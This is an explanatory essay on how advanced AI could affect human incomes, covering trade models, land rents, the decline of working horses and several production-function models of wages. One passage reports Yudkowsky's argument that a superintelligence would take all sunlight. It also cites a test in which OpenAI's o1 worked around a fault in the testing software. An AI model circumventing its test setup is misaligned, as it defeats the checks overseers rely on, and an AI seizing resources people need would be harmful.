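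| Situation | US income per worker | Chinese income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Free trade, after China becomes 4 times as good at making its own export (good 2) | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Free trade, after China becomes 16 times as good at making America's export (good 1) | 0.5 | 0.20 |

In the last row, a unit of good 2 costs 4 units of good 1 in both countries, so they stop trading. Americans lose everything they had gained from trade, although they are as productive as ever and China has put up no barriers. They can go back to making both goods themselves, so their income doesn't fall below 0.5.

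Americans can lose even if trade increases. Samuelson adds a third good that both countries make at first, and then doubles China's productivity in it. The United States stops making the good and imports all it uses. American income per worker falls by 21%, from 0.53 to 0.42, though it is still above the 0.33 workers would earn without trade.

A country can also suffer from its own progress. If demand for good 2 is inelastic, meaning that people buy only a little more of it when the price drops, China's fourfold improvement can push the price down so far that its income falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Carers could likewise end up earning less if better tools let each of them look after four times as many patients but the leader wanted only a little more care.

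Samuelson saw a similar pattern in American history, as farming moved west and textile mills moved from New England to the low-wage South. But he didn't conclude that countries should use tariffs, which he thought often did more harm than good. Sha and Hughes's *New Thinking in International Trade*, the record of a 2006 conference on Samuelson's argument and related work, reports a reply from the economist Phillip Swagel. He accepted the theory but said that in practice, China's rise had not reduced America's gains from trade, and that consumers had benefited greatly from cheaper manufactured goods.

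That experience is only a rough guide to trade with a leader whose machines might learn a new job in months. Smith worries about how fast people could adapt. He imagines that AI takes over medicine, and that ten years later computing power becomes so valuable for other uses that people should be doctors again, but by then the medical schools have declined. In Samuelson's model, Americans can resume making good 2 at once, as well as before. But people who had bought all their software from the leader for ten years might have forgotten how to write it.

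## How people fare if the leader stops trading with them

A leader that makes everything for itself has no reason to buy other people's work. But those people could still work for one another. Farmers could sell food to weavers and buy cloth from them, and teachers, builders and dentists could go on serving their neighbours as before.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes this argument in *In Praise of Job Destruction*, an essay in favour of technologies that replace workers. He was responding to the fear that a handful of AI owners will get all the new wealth and leave everyone else to starve. He asks why fruit pickers and textile workers displaced by robots couldn't go back to picking fruit and making clothes without robots, and trade with each other.

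If the owners sell what their robots make, Huemer points out, their customers must be able to afford it. If they keep it, everyone else still needs food and clothes, so the old workers still have buyers. He adds that what people can buy depends on what they produce. A population that can produce as much as before can therefore buy as much as before from its own members. If the leader stopped trading, the rest of society would lose a supplier but would be no worse off than if the intelligence explosion had never happened.

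If people went on living as before, many would still go hungry, as they do now even though everyone is free to trade. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and that about a billion can't afford a healthy diet.

The argument also assumes that people keep the land, energy, machines and know-how they had before, and that their markets and courts still work. But the leader shares the planet with them, and may want their farmland even if it has no use for farm workers.

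### When the leader wants the land but not the workers

Suppose a field yields crops worth 10 a year. The labourer who works it earns 6, and the owner keeps the other 4. A leader that no longer buys anyone's work wants the field for solar panels and offers a rent of 50, which it can pay in goods its machines make. The owner accepts, so his income rises from 4 to 50 and the labourer loses her job. Nobody has used force or broken a law, and the field brings in five times as much as before.

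The labourer can't save her job by accepting lower pay. Even if she worked for nothing, the field would yield only 10, 40 less than the leader offers in rent. She could look for work on another farm, but the leader may be making the same offer there.

As fewer fields were farmed, food would become scarcer and more expensive. A farmer who had to pay a rent of 50 and a wage of 6 would need to sell the crop for 56 instead of 10. At that price, a wage of 6 would buy less than a fifth as much food as before. Wages might rise too, but displaced labourers competing for fewer farm jobs would tend to push them down.

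The owner has 46 more to spend, and he might hire the labourer as a gardener for more than she earned before. That works well if the leader rents only a few fields. If it rents half of them, food production falls by about half, and rent paid in computers or furniture can't replace the lost food. The leader would have to sell people food, or farmers would have to grow more on the remaining land.

A leader would probably start with land that few people use, such as deserts. But if it started with 0.1% of the world's land and the amount it needed doubled every year, roughly the pace Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, it would need all the land in about ten years. It could put this off by using land more efficiently, building at sea or moving into space.

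Energy and minerals could become expensive sooner, because a growing industry needs them wherever it builds. Farmers need fuel and fertiliser, so higher energy prices would raise food prices even where the leader took no farmland.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a version of this in which AI companies buy up land, power supplies and chip makers until they absorb much of the world economy. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. He expects government backing to let these companies raise money more cheaply than other buyers, and governments to exempt them from some rules on land and energy. He cites Amazon's $650 million purchase of a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania, though that is a single purchase by a very large company.

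Owners can refuse the leader's offer, but refusing may cost them more than the rent they turn down. The farmer who owns the field in the example could go on growing crops worth 10. But if the government taxes land at a fifth of its market rent, the leader's offer raises the tax to 10, the full value of the crop.

Huemer says that if AI replaced every human job, scarcity would be over, because no one's work could add anything to production. The field is a counterexample. The labourer can still grow as much food as ever, and people still want it. She has no job because land has become scarcer and someone else can pay more for it.

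### What happened to working horses

Machines took over horses' work in the twentieth century, and economists have long asked whether the same could happen to people. Wassily Leontief made the comparison in 1983. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), point out that for decades new technology did not seem to reduce demand for horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but farms and growing cities needed more animals. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

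Then cars and tractors arrived. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, recorded the decline:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

England had 3.25 million working horses at their peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark gives these figures in a passage reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage didn't pay for its feed.

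American farms fit this explanation. Horses never ran out of useful work. Csorba reports that about a third of farms still used horses or mules for at least a day's work in 1956, and that horse-drawn machines sowed about 12% of the land planted by corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of those farms used their animals on fewer than ten days that year, and had to feed them every day. Tractors were also cheaper to run. A 1943 study in the South found that replacing mules with tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs.

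The land that grew hay and oats for horses could also feed cattle or people. A horse therefore had to earn at least what its feed was worth to someone else, much as the labourer in the earlier example had to compete with solar panels.

Many of the horses ended up as pet food. By Csorba's figures, in 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% as many horses for pet food as disappeared from farms, but from 1948 to 1958 the figure averaged about 40%.

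An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) dates "peak horse" in America to the 1910s and raises the question of what would happen to people who own no property, such as the labourer, if their work, like that of horses, were no longer worth the cost of supporting them.

### Yudkowsky's $77 of sunlight

In 2024, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to superintelligent AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who expect such an AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else it could use.

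Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap that keeps the Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, of which the same fraction is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it.

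People might hope to trade their work for the sunlight. Yudkowsky likens this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth more than $77 to him, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use $77 of sunlight to make something that the AI valued more than anything it could make with that light itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd.

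Comparative advantage doesn't settle how people would fare, because Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that both sides survive. It doesn't compare the value of people's work with the value of the land or sunlight that keeps them alive. Besides horses, Yudkowsky cites Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to European settlers than their land.

His conclusion depends on the AI wanting ever more energy. He argues that a company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model worked around a fault in the testing software to complete the exercise. This is evidence that the model persisted at a task someone had set, which is very different from wanting all the Sun's light.

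The conclusion also depends on the AI not caring about people at all. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the needs of everyone alive at 800 gigawatts. Even if crops turned only 1% of the sunlight they received into food energy, feeding everyone would take less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly could spare that much. So could a company or government with the same technology, and its members would presumably have families and friends to feed.

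Yudkowsky's comparison shows who would win an auction for the sunlight, but owners don't have to sell. If everyone had a secure right to enough sunlight to live on, hardly anyone would sell all of it, whatever the leader offered. That right would be secure only if the leader respected property, because otherwise the leader could take the light. A leader that respects property is most dangerous to people who own none, because they must buy food from owners to whom the leader can offer more.

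### What people have that horses lacked

Huemer expects people to go off and produce things for one another. Horses couldn't do that, and they had no say in whether their owners kept them. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives further reasons to expect people to do better than horses did. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at every job horses did, so there was little for horses to specialise in, whereas AI is likely to be much better than people at some things and only slightly better at others. People can also use new technology, but a horse can't drive a tractor. Finally, Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and spend the profits on things that other people make.

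If the leader stops trading, it keeps the best AI and buys nobody's work, so the rest of society would have only the technology it had already bought, copied or invented. That technology could still help a great deal, but it might not be enough for people to keep the land. A machine that doubled the field's yield from 10 to 20 would still leave the farmer 30 short of the leader's rent of 50.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasise that people can own capital, vote and, if all else fails, revolt. In the example, the labourer would need to own only 12% of the field to collect 6 a year in rent, as much as she used to earn by working there.

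But most people who depend on wages own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's finding that in every known society the poorer half has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth. They also cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. For similar reasons, IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* recommends that workers own part of the capital that replaces them.

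How people fare also depends on what they own. Land that the leader needed would gain value, but shares in a taxi company might become worthless, and so might a house in a town that depended on one factory. A family could therefore lose most of its savings at the same time as its wages, without anyone taking anything from it.

Voters could respond with laws that reserve farmland for food, limit how much electricity the leader may buy, or tax its rents. These laws would help only where a government could enforce them against the leader. People in other countries could not vote in the leader's country, but their governments could still control land and mines at home.

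Revolt might also be less of a threat than in the past. Carvalho notes that European elites shared power and wealth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots endangered them and disrupted industry. If AI and robots did the work, a strike would stop much less of it, and governments could use AI to suppress dissent. A leader that had stopped trading would be especially hard to pressure with strikes, because it would already be doing without everyone else's labour.

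### The cost of a sudden break

If the leader stopped trading, people might not be able to go straight back to their old lives, even with their land and machines intact. They may have spent years buying the leader's services and reorganising their work around them.

Carvalho warns that a firm which cuts its staff and rebuilds its operations around AI becomes dependent on its AI supplier. The supplier can then raise its prices until it takes most of the firm's profit, or threaten to cut off access. He imagines an AI industry that could do the same to a whole country, much as a national strike would.

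Suppose a payroll company with 100 employees switches to the leader's AI and keeps ten of them. If the leader withdraws the AI overnight, the company can handle only a tenth of its old work. If it can train 15 new people a year, it needs six years to get back to 100. Hospitals and farms that use the company have trouble paying their own staff, so they fall behind as well. If the leader instead phased out the AI over six years, the company could train replacements as it went.

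Carvalho also expects people to learn fewer skills once AI does the work better, and to have fewer skilled people to learn from. The rest of society could then become less productive than before the leader appeared. He argues this from theory and doesn't estimate how fast skills would fade. The speed would probably vary a lot between jobs. A retired accountant might be useful again within weeks, but if medical schools had declined, as in Smith's example, new surgeons would take many years to train.

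People could fall back on open-weight AI models, which they could run on computers they already owned for as long as the hardware lasted and they had electricity. These models might do much of the payroll company's work, even if they were far less capable than the leader's. They would be less help in replacing a medicine or a spare part that only the leader had been making.

A sudden end to trade with the leader would hurt some of the richest places most. A city whose power grid, hospitals and food deliveries all ran on the leader's systems could be in serious trouble within days. A farming village that had never used those systems might hardly be affected, as long as the villagers still had their fields.

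## What human labour is worth when machines can do every job

If machines can do every job a person can, and the leader keeps trading or its technology spreads, people might still find work, but it might pay very little. Economists study this with production functions, which are formulas for how output depends on labour, equipment, land and knowledge. They usually assume that many firms compete for each worker. A leader with no rivals could pay less, as in the earlier example of carers who had only one buyer.

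### How a production function sets the wage

A common example is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.3 · T^0.1

Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. T is land and anything else that nobody can make more of. A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land doubles output.

An extra hour of labour adds 0.6 × Y/L to output, which is the hourly wage under competition. Multiplying this by L gives total wages of 0.6 × Y, so workers get 60% of output. Owners of capital get 30% and landowners get 10%.

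If the number of workers doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by only 52%, because twice as many people share the same machines and land. The wage falls by 24%. If machines and land double too, the wage stays the same. Better technology raises the wage in proportion.

The effect of a machine on wages depends partly on whether it adds to capital (K) or labour (L) in the formula. A loom adds to K and makes a weaver's hour more valuable. A machine that can do everything a worker does adds to L, even though its owner buys it as equipment. Most of the capital built over the past two centuries needed people to run it, which weakens the argument, made by some critics of pessimistic forecasts, that AI is just another kind of capital and will raise wages as earlier capital did. Automatic telephone exchanges, by contrast, replaced their operators completely, and the operators had to look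 for work that machines couldn't yet do.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

*Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) models economic growth with machines that could replace workers instead of helping them. In this model, the economy could easily grow ten times as fast, or faster, while wages fell as quickly as computer prices.

A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models machines that both help and replace workers, and explains how wages could rise before they fall. Machines raise the value of human work when they get better at jobs they already do, and lower it when they take over jobs from people. They start with the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, so the gain to wages is larger than the loss at first, but the loss can be larger once machines do most jobs.

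A workshop that makes chairs in ten steps shows both effects. Each step takes a person an hour, and wood is so plentiful that it costs nothing. Without machines, an hour of work produces a tenth of a chair. If machines do five of the steps almost for free, an hour of work produces a fifth of a chair. If they do nine, it produces a whole chair. Workshops compete for workers, so wages rise tenfold even though machines now do nine of the ten steps.

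Suppose machines can then do the tenth step of making a chair as well. Owners keep building machines until wood runs short, and most of the price of a chair goes to whoever owns the forests. If a machine can do a step for the price of a hundredth of a chair, nobody will pay a person more than that to do it. The hourly wage drops from one chair to 0.01 chairs, a tenth of what people earned before there were any machines.

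If wood stayed plentiful, however, a chair would cost only the machine time for its ten steps. If all the steps cost the same, an hour's wage would then buy a tenth of a chair, no matter how cheap machines became. Workers would lose the gains they had made along the way, but they would earn as much as at the start. Much of the later disagreement about wages is about whether something in the real economy is scarce in the way that wood can be in this example.

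### Barnett's argument from scarce land

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Matthew Barnett, January 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Using it on a large scale is therefore like adding an enormous number of workers to the labour supply.

Wages could fall quickly if companies built AI workers faster than other equipment. In the formula above, multiplying labour by ten while capital and land stay fixed cuts the wage to 40% of its old level. Barnett finds it plausible that AI workers would be built faster, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task.

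Investors would respond by building more capital, because each machine or building earns more when there is more labour to use it. If they continue until the return on capital is back to its old level, capital grows in proportion to output. If technology also stays the same, output grows as L^(6/7) and the wage changes as L^(−1/7). Ten times the labour supply cuts the wage to about 72% of its original level, and a thousand times cuts it to about 37%. The wage falls only because land can't grow along with everything else.

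The size of the fall depends heavily on land's share of income. Capital's share is 30% in every row of this table.

| Land's share | Wage with 10 times the labour | Wage with 1,000 times the labour | Improvement in technology that would cancel a thousandfold increase in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | None |
| 5% | 85% | 61% | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 72% | 37% | 2-fold |
| 30% | 37% | 5% | 8-fold |

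Human workers' share of output falls much further than their wage. If the labour supply grows tenfold and all the new workers are machines, people supply a tenth of the labour. With land's share at 10%, their share of output falls from 60% to 6%.

As the last column shows, fairly modest technological progress could keep wages from falling. If machine labour grew a thousandfold over 20 years, technology would have to double in that time, which is an improvement of about 3.5% a year. An intelligence explosion might well bring faster progress than that. Barnett accepts that AI could speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years.

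He is more pessimistic about the long run, because physical limits constrain how good technology can get. Even growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more machines pushes wages down.

Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often held wages near subsistence. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. If a machine can do a person's job with less energy than the person needs in food, wages can stay below subsistence, because machines maintain the supply of labour.

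Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He didn't calculate these odds from his formula, and they also allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. Even if wages fell that far, he thinks people could still live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

Better technology also doesn't restore the amount of land a wage can rent. In the formula, an hour's wage divided by the rent on a unit of land equals 6 × T/L, which doesn't depend on A. If labour rises tenfold, an hour's wage rents a tenth as much land. If rent were the whole cost of food, workers could eat as well as before only if each field yielded ten times as much. The average wage could therefore buy more software and furniture while rent took up more of a worker's pay.

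### Conditions for wages to rise

The Stanford economist Phil Trammell looks at the same problem more generally in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He points out that in nearly every economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers the labour share, so wages can rise or fall.

One of his conditions is how similar machines and people are. If they are perfect substitutes, they are interchangeable at a fixed rate, such as one machine for every two workers. If they are imperfect substitutes, machines can produce everything without people, but a person still adds something slightly different. The other condition is what happens to output when both labour and capital double.

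| When labour and capital double, output | Wages with imperfect substitutes | Wages with perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| doubles | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Rise | Rise |

Barnett's case is in the top right, because scarce land keeps output from doubling. Trammell thinks this effect is weak at present, since only a small part of output pays for natural resources. But he limits that judgement to economies fairly close to today's, and one with a thousand times as much machine labour would be very different.

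When machines are imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise greatly while the human share of output falls close to zero. Output in this case can be written as Y = (√M + √H)², where M is machine labour and H is human labour. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so people get half. If machine labour grows to 100 units while human labour stays at one, output is 121 and the wage is 11, or 9% of output. With 10,000 units of machine labour, the wage is 101, or 1% of output.

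Trammell also argues, against a common worry, that people could still earn a decent wage for work a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If nothing else is scarce, a kilowatt-hour can now produce valuable goods, so its owner can charge a lot for it, and the worker's pay doesn't have to fall to today's price of electricity.

Even if land is plentiful, wages could also fall if the people who buy tools for workers bought robots instead. In one of Trammell's models, owners divide their capital between robots that work alone and tools that people use. If tools earn a third of what workers and tools produce together, a fourfold rise in the productivity of robots leaves workers with an eighth of their tools and halves their wages. Workers' own productivity would have to double to make up for this. Wages therefore depend heavily on whether inventors improve the tools people use as well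 as improving robots.

Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost the same as his own. They disagree more about how likely those conditions are, or at least about which to emphasise. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that wages could rise or fall depending on natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

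### Restrepo's model of abundant computing

Restrepo assumes that computing keeps growing without limit and that nothing except computing and human skill is scarce. Machines can do any job if they use enough computing. In the long run, a simplified version of his formula for output is

Y = a · (Q + c · H)

When machines can do every job, people earn the value of the computing it would take to replace them. If an hour of human work saves c units of computing, and each unit can produce a units of output, the hourly wage is a · c.

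In the chair workshop with plenty of wood, suppose a machine needs one unit of computing for each of the first nine steps and 11 for the tenth, carving. A chair takes 20 units, so a is 0.05. A person who carves saves 11 units an hour and earns 0.55 of a chair. Any other step would earn only 0.05, so everyone becomes a carver.

| For every 100 hours people work | Chairs made | Chairs paid as wages | Labour share |
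|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 8,900 units of computing | 500 | 55 | 11% |
| 1,098,900 units of computing | 55,000 | 55 | 0.1% |

The carvers earn more than five times as much as they did without machines. But when output later grows from 500 chairs to 55,000, the entire increase goes to the owners of computers. The carvers' wage stops growing because adding computers doesn't change how much computing a carver saves.

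Better software could change the wage. If every step needed half as much computing, a carver would save half as much computing, but each unit of computing would make twice as many chairs, so the wage would still be 0.55 of a chair. If only carving became twice as efficient, the wage would drop to 0.38 of a chair. In this model, the greatest risk to workers' wages is progress concentrated on the jobs they do best.

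Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power to show how small the labour share could become. He cites figures of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a brain and a 2023 estimate of about 10^21 for all the world's computers, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He also cites a possible long-run total of 10^54, at which point eight billion brains would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the world's computing.

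Comparing computers with brains suggests that the labour share could stay well above zero for some time after machines learn to do every job, because there would be too few computers to replace everyone. But the wage is set by how much computing an AI needs to do a person's job, which this comparison doesn't measure.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI. If a small group of workers left to live in a zone without AI, they would produce as much there as they did before AGI. Their move couldn't increase total output, because a competitive economy already makes the most of its resources. So what they added to output in the AGI economy, and therefore earned, must have been worth at least as much as what they would produce in the zone. Some workers could still lose, since the argument covers only workers' total earnings.

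Restrepo's argument, like Huemer's suggestion that displaced workers could go back to serving one another, fails if the AI economy outbids people for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but a rise in rents doesn't help a labourer who owns no land.

### Tasks that only people can do

The carvers would do much better if machines couldn't carve at all. Economists call a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study how growth and incomes change as machines take over more tasks. If the remaining tasks are essential, they can hold back the whole economy, and the people who do them can be very well paid.

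For example, let output be 2 / (1/m + 1/h), where m is the amount of machine work and h is the amount of human work. With one unit of each, output is 1, and people get half of it. Ten times as much machine work raises output to 1.8 and the wage from 0.5 to 1.65, so people get 91% of output. As machine work grows without limit, output approaches 2 and nearly all of it goes to human workers. By then, making machines more productive barely raises output, because there aren't enough people to do the other task.

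High wages for bottleneck work depend on machines being unable to do it at a reasonable cost. People lose this advantage once machines can do every task. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages stop growing and the labour share tends to zero if automation is fast enough.

One possible lasting bottleneck is checking AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect cheaper computing to keep lowering the cost of doing a task, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. Pay for work that a computer can measure would then fall towards the cost of computing, even in highly skilled professions. People who can tell whether AI's work is right, or who accept liability if it isn't, could still earn a lot.

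But this work may not last either. Catalini and colleagues warn that if AI does the routine work, junior staff won't get the practice they need to become expert checkers. Experts who record their judgements also produce the data that companies use to train their replacements. And firms may find it profitable to skip the checking. If one result in 1,000 is wrong and each mistake costs the firm £1,000, a perfect check of one result is worth only £1 to it, although a mistake may harm other people much more.

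AI could also check other AI systems. Catalini and colleagues think this would give false confidence, because similar systems are likely to miss the same mistakes. That is a good reason to keep human checkers for now, but it doesn't show that people will always notice more mistakes than a well-designed group of different AI systems.

Poor machine work can also protect jobs. Suppose making a chair takes ten steps, and the chair's value depends on the quality of all ten multiplied together. If machines do nine of the steps at 90% of a person's quality, the chair is worth only 39% as much as one made entirely by people, so the workshop might keep its staff for all ten steps. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. This protection ends once machines work as well as people do.

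### Services that people want from other people

Some customers care whether a person does the work. Even if a machine could play a violin concerto perfectly, they would still pay to hear a human violinist. Better machines can't replace a service that buyers value only when a person provides it.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What Will Be Scarce?* that demand for such work will grow. People want some things partly because others want them and can't have them. This desire depends on comparison with others, so getting richer doesn't satisfy it. In an experiment with art, Imas and a colleague found that AI involvement removed the extra value people placed on exclusivity. He therefore expects automated industries to shrink as a share of the economy and what he calls the relational sector to grow. Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And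 Human Touch More Valuable* (2026) quotes him as saying that the usual fear about jobs "gets the structural economics backward".

He and Trammell discussed the idea on a podcast, which *What remains scarce after AGI* summarises. Their examples of work that people may want a human to do include medicine, art and personal services.

These examples aren't equally convincing. A concert with a human violinist is a different product from one without, but most patients go to a doctor mainly to get well. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. He also imagines a therapist made up of the world's best experts, who knows the patient perfectly and is always available. He thinks enough computing could make up for whatever is missing, though it might cost too much to be practical.

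Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives several reasons why labour's share of income might not stay high even if some people always want human services. Many other things, such as land by the sea, may also remain scarce, and people may spend their money on those instead. Some goods may stay valuable even when they become abundant. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a play can't spend it on something else, and machines might make the alternatives far more enjoyable.

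Wages could still rise. If incomes grew a hundredfold, 1% of the new income spent on human services would be five times as much as 20% of the old income.

The value of human labour also depends on who has the money. If a thousand people owned nearly all the machines, each would have to employ a million others to provide a billion jobs, and they probably wouldn't want that many musicians, waiters and tutors. If millions of people owned shares in the machines, demand for these services would come from many more people.

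### Wages when people and AI work in teams

Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model the effect of AI on firms as well as on individual workers. The example in *Organizing Intelligence* has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The firm needs both skills, so a coder working alone scores only 1.8 overall, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. Coordinators are bad at both tasks but help larger teams work together.

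Firms can also run as many copies of an AI as they like, at a cost of 1 per copy. Wages are in the same units, and anyone who doesn't take a job gets 0.25.

| What AI can do | Wage of a coder or writer | Wage of a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Match the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Beat everyone at coding and writing, but not coordinate better | 0.39 | 0.48 |

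In the second row, all 14 people keep their jobs, because a mixed team of coders and writers is still better than a team of average AI copies. But competition from AI lowers the price of what these teams sell, so wages drop by 30% for coders and writers and by 46% for coordinators.

These wage cuts look different when measured by what the wages can buy. On the paper's formulas, the price of the firms' own product drops from 0.30 to about 0.20. A coder's wage therefore buys about 14.4 units of it instead of 13.8, though a coordinator's buys only 6.4 instead of 8.0. Workers who mostly bought things that AI made cheaper might hardly notice the wage cut, but those who spent most of their pay on rent would feel nearly all of it.

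In the third row, coordinators earn more than coders and writers for the first time. The AI is now better than any person at coding and writing, but its copies still have trouble working together, so a human coordinator can make them more productive. If AI also becomes good at coordinating, some or all coordinators lose their jobs.

Changes in the size of firms can temporarily raise wages that would otherwise fall. In another example from the paper, better AI lets firms grow, and larger firms value human coordinators more, so coordinators' pay rises before further progress lowers it. If the firms had stayed the same size, coordinators' pay would have fallen from the start.

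The team stresses that these are not forecasts. The exact figures depend on invented skills and prices, and the 0.25 that people get without a job is also an assumption. If scarce land or energy made it harder for people to support themselves, wages could fall below that level.

### The models side by side

| Model | Main assumptions | Wage | Human labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Computers get cheaper and gradually take over most jobs | Rises, then can fall as fast as computer prices | Falls towards zero |
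| Barnett | Machines fully replace workers, land is scarce and technology reaches its limits | May rise for years, but probably falls below subsistence eventually | Falls towards zero |
| Trammell, imperfect substitutes | Nothing is scarce except labour, and capital is all of one kind | Rises | Falls towards zero |
| Trammell, robots or tools | Owners can move capital from workers' tools to robots, which improve faster | Can fall towards zero | Falls towards zero |
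| Restrepo | Computing grows without limit, and only computing and skill are scarce | Settles at the value of the computing saved; total wages stay at or above their old level | Falls towards zero |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, lasting bottleneck | Only people can do an essential task | Rises | Stays high |
| Imas's relational sector | Richer customers spend more of their income on services from people | Rises | Could stay high |
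| *Organizing Intelligence*, 14-person example | Firms can copy AI at a constant cost | Falls by 30–46% at first, and by 80–91% once AI is better at both tasks | Not calculated |

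## What happens to wages when the change is sudden

Software can spread around the world in a day, but power stations, factories and machines take months or years to build. If AI suddenly adds a huge number of workers to the economy, everyone has to share the equipment that already exists. An hour of work then produces less, so hourly wages fall.

A simpler production function, Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), leaves out land and gives the owners of capital a third of output. The wage is proportional to (K/L)^(1/3). If AI makes the labour supply ten times as large overnight, the wage falls to about 46% of its old level, while output and the earnings of each machine and building rise to about 4.6 times theirs. Once investors have increased the capital stock tenfold, the wage returns to its old level.

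| Time for capital to double | Wage after 1 year | Wage after 3 years | Years until the wage recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | 93% | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 52% | 66% | 6.6 |
| 4 years | 49% | 55% | 13 |
| 24 years (about 3% growth a year) | 47% | 48% | 80 |

The doubling times in the top three rows are within the range of Binder's estimates.

If the same tenfold increase in labour took 20 years, capital would have to grow by only 12% a year to keep the wage from falling. The table also covers only the case where the labour supply stops growing after the first jump. If it kept doubling every six months while capital doubled every year, the wage would fall by another 21% a year.

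### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In the formula above, AI can do any work a person can. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models how wages change while machines can still do only some of that work. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which can mean how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost no computing, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. Machines are as good as people at tasks below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises exponentially over time.

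At the start of the simulations, 39% of tasks need a person, but people supply only 18% of the economy's capacity for work. People are therefore scarce, and the model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, compared with 0.16 for the same amount of machine capacity. As machines learn more tasks, the share that needs a person can fall below people's share of capacity. Some people then have to take work that machines can also do, and competition pushes everyone's wage down to what a machine earns, which has risen to 0.5 by then. Wages can therefore fall by almost two-thirds while more than a tenth of tasks still need a person.

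| Scenario | How automation advances | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines learn 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise nearly as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines learn every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines learn every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
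| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but never learn them all | Collapse early, then start to grow again around year 9 |

The 5-year and 20-year limits come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within that range. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave more than a 10% chance to each of three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. These were his own judgements, not results from the model.

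After wages collapse in the baseline scenario, output grows by 18% a year but wages stay at 0.5, so owners of capital receive all the growth. In the bout of automation, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines for the newly automated tasks, and workers become scarce again in the tasks that are never automated.

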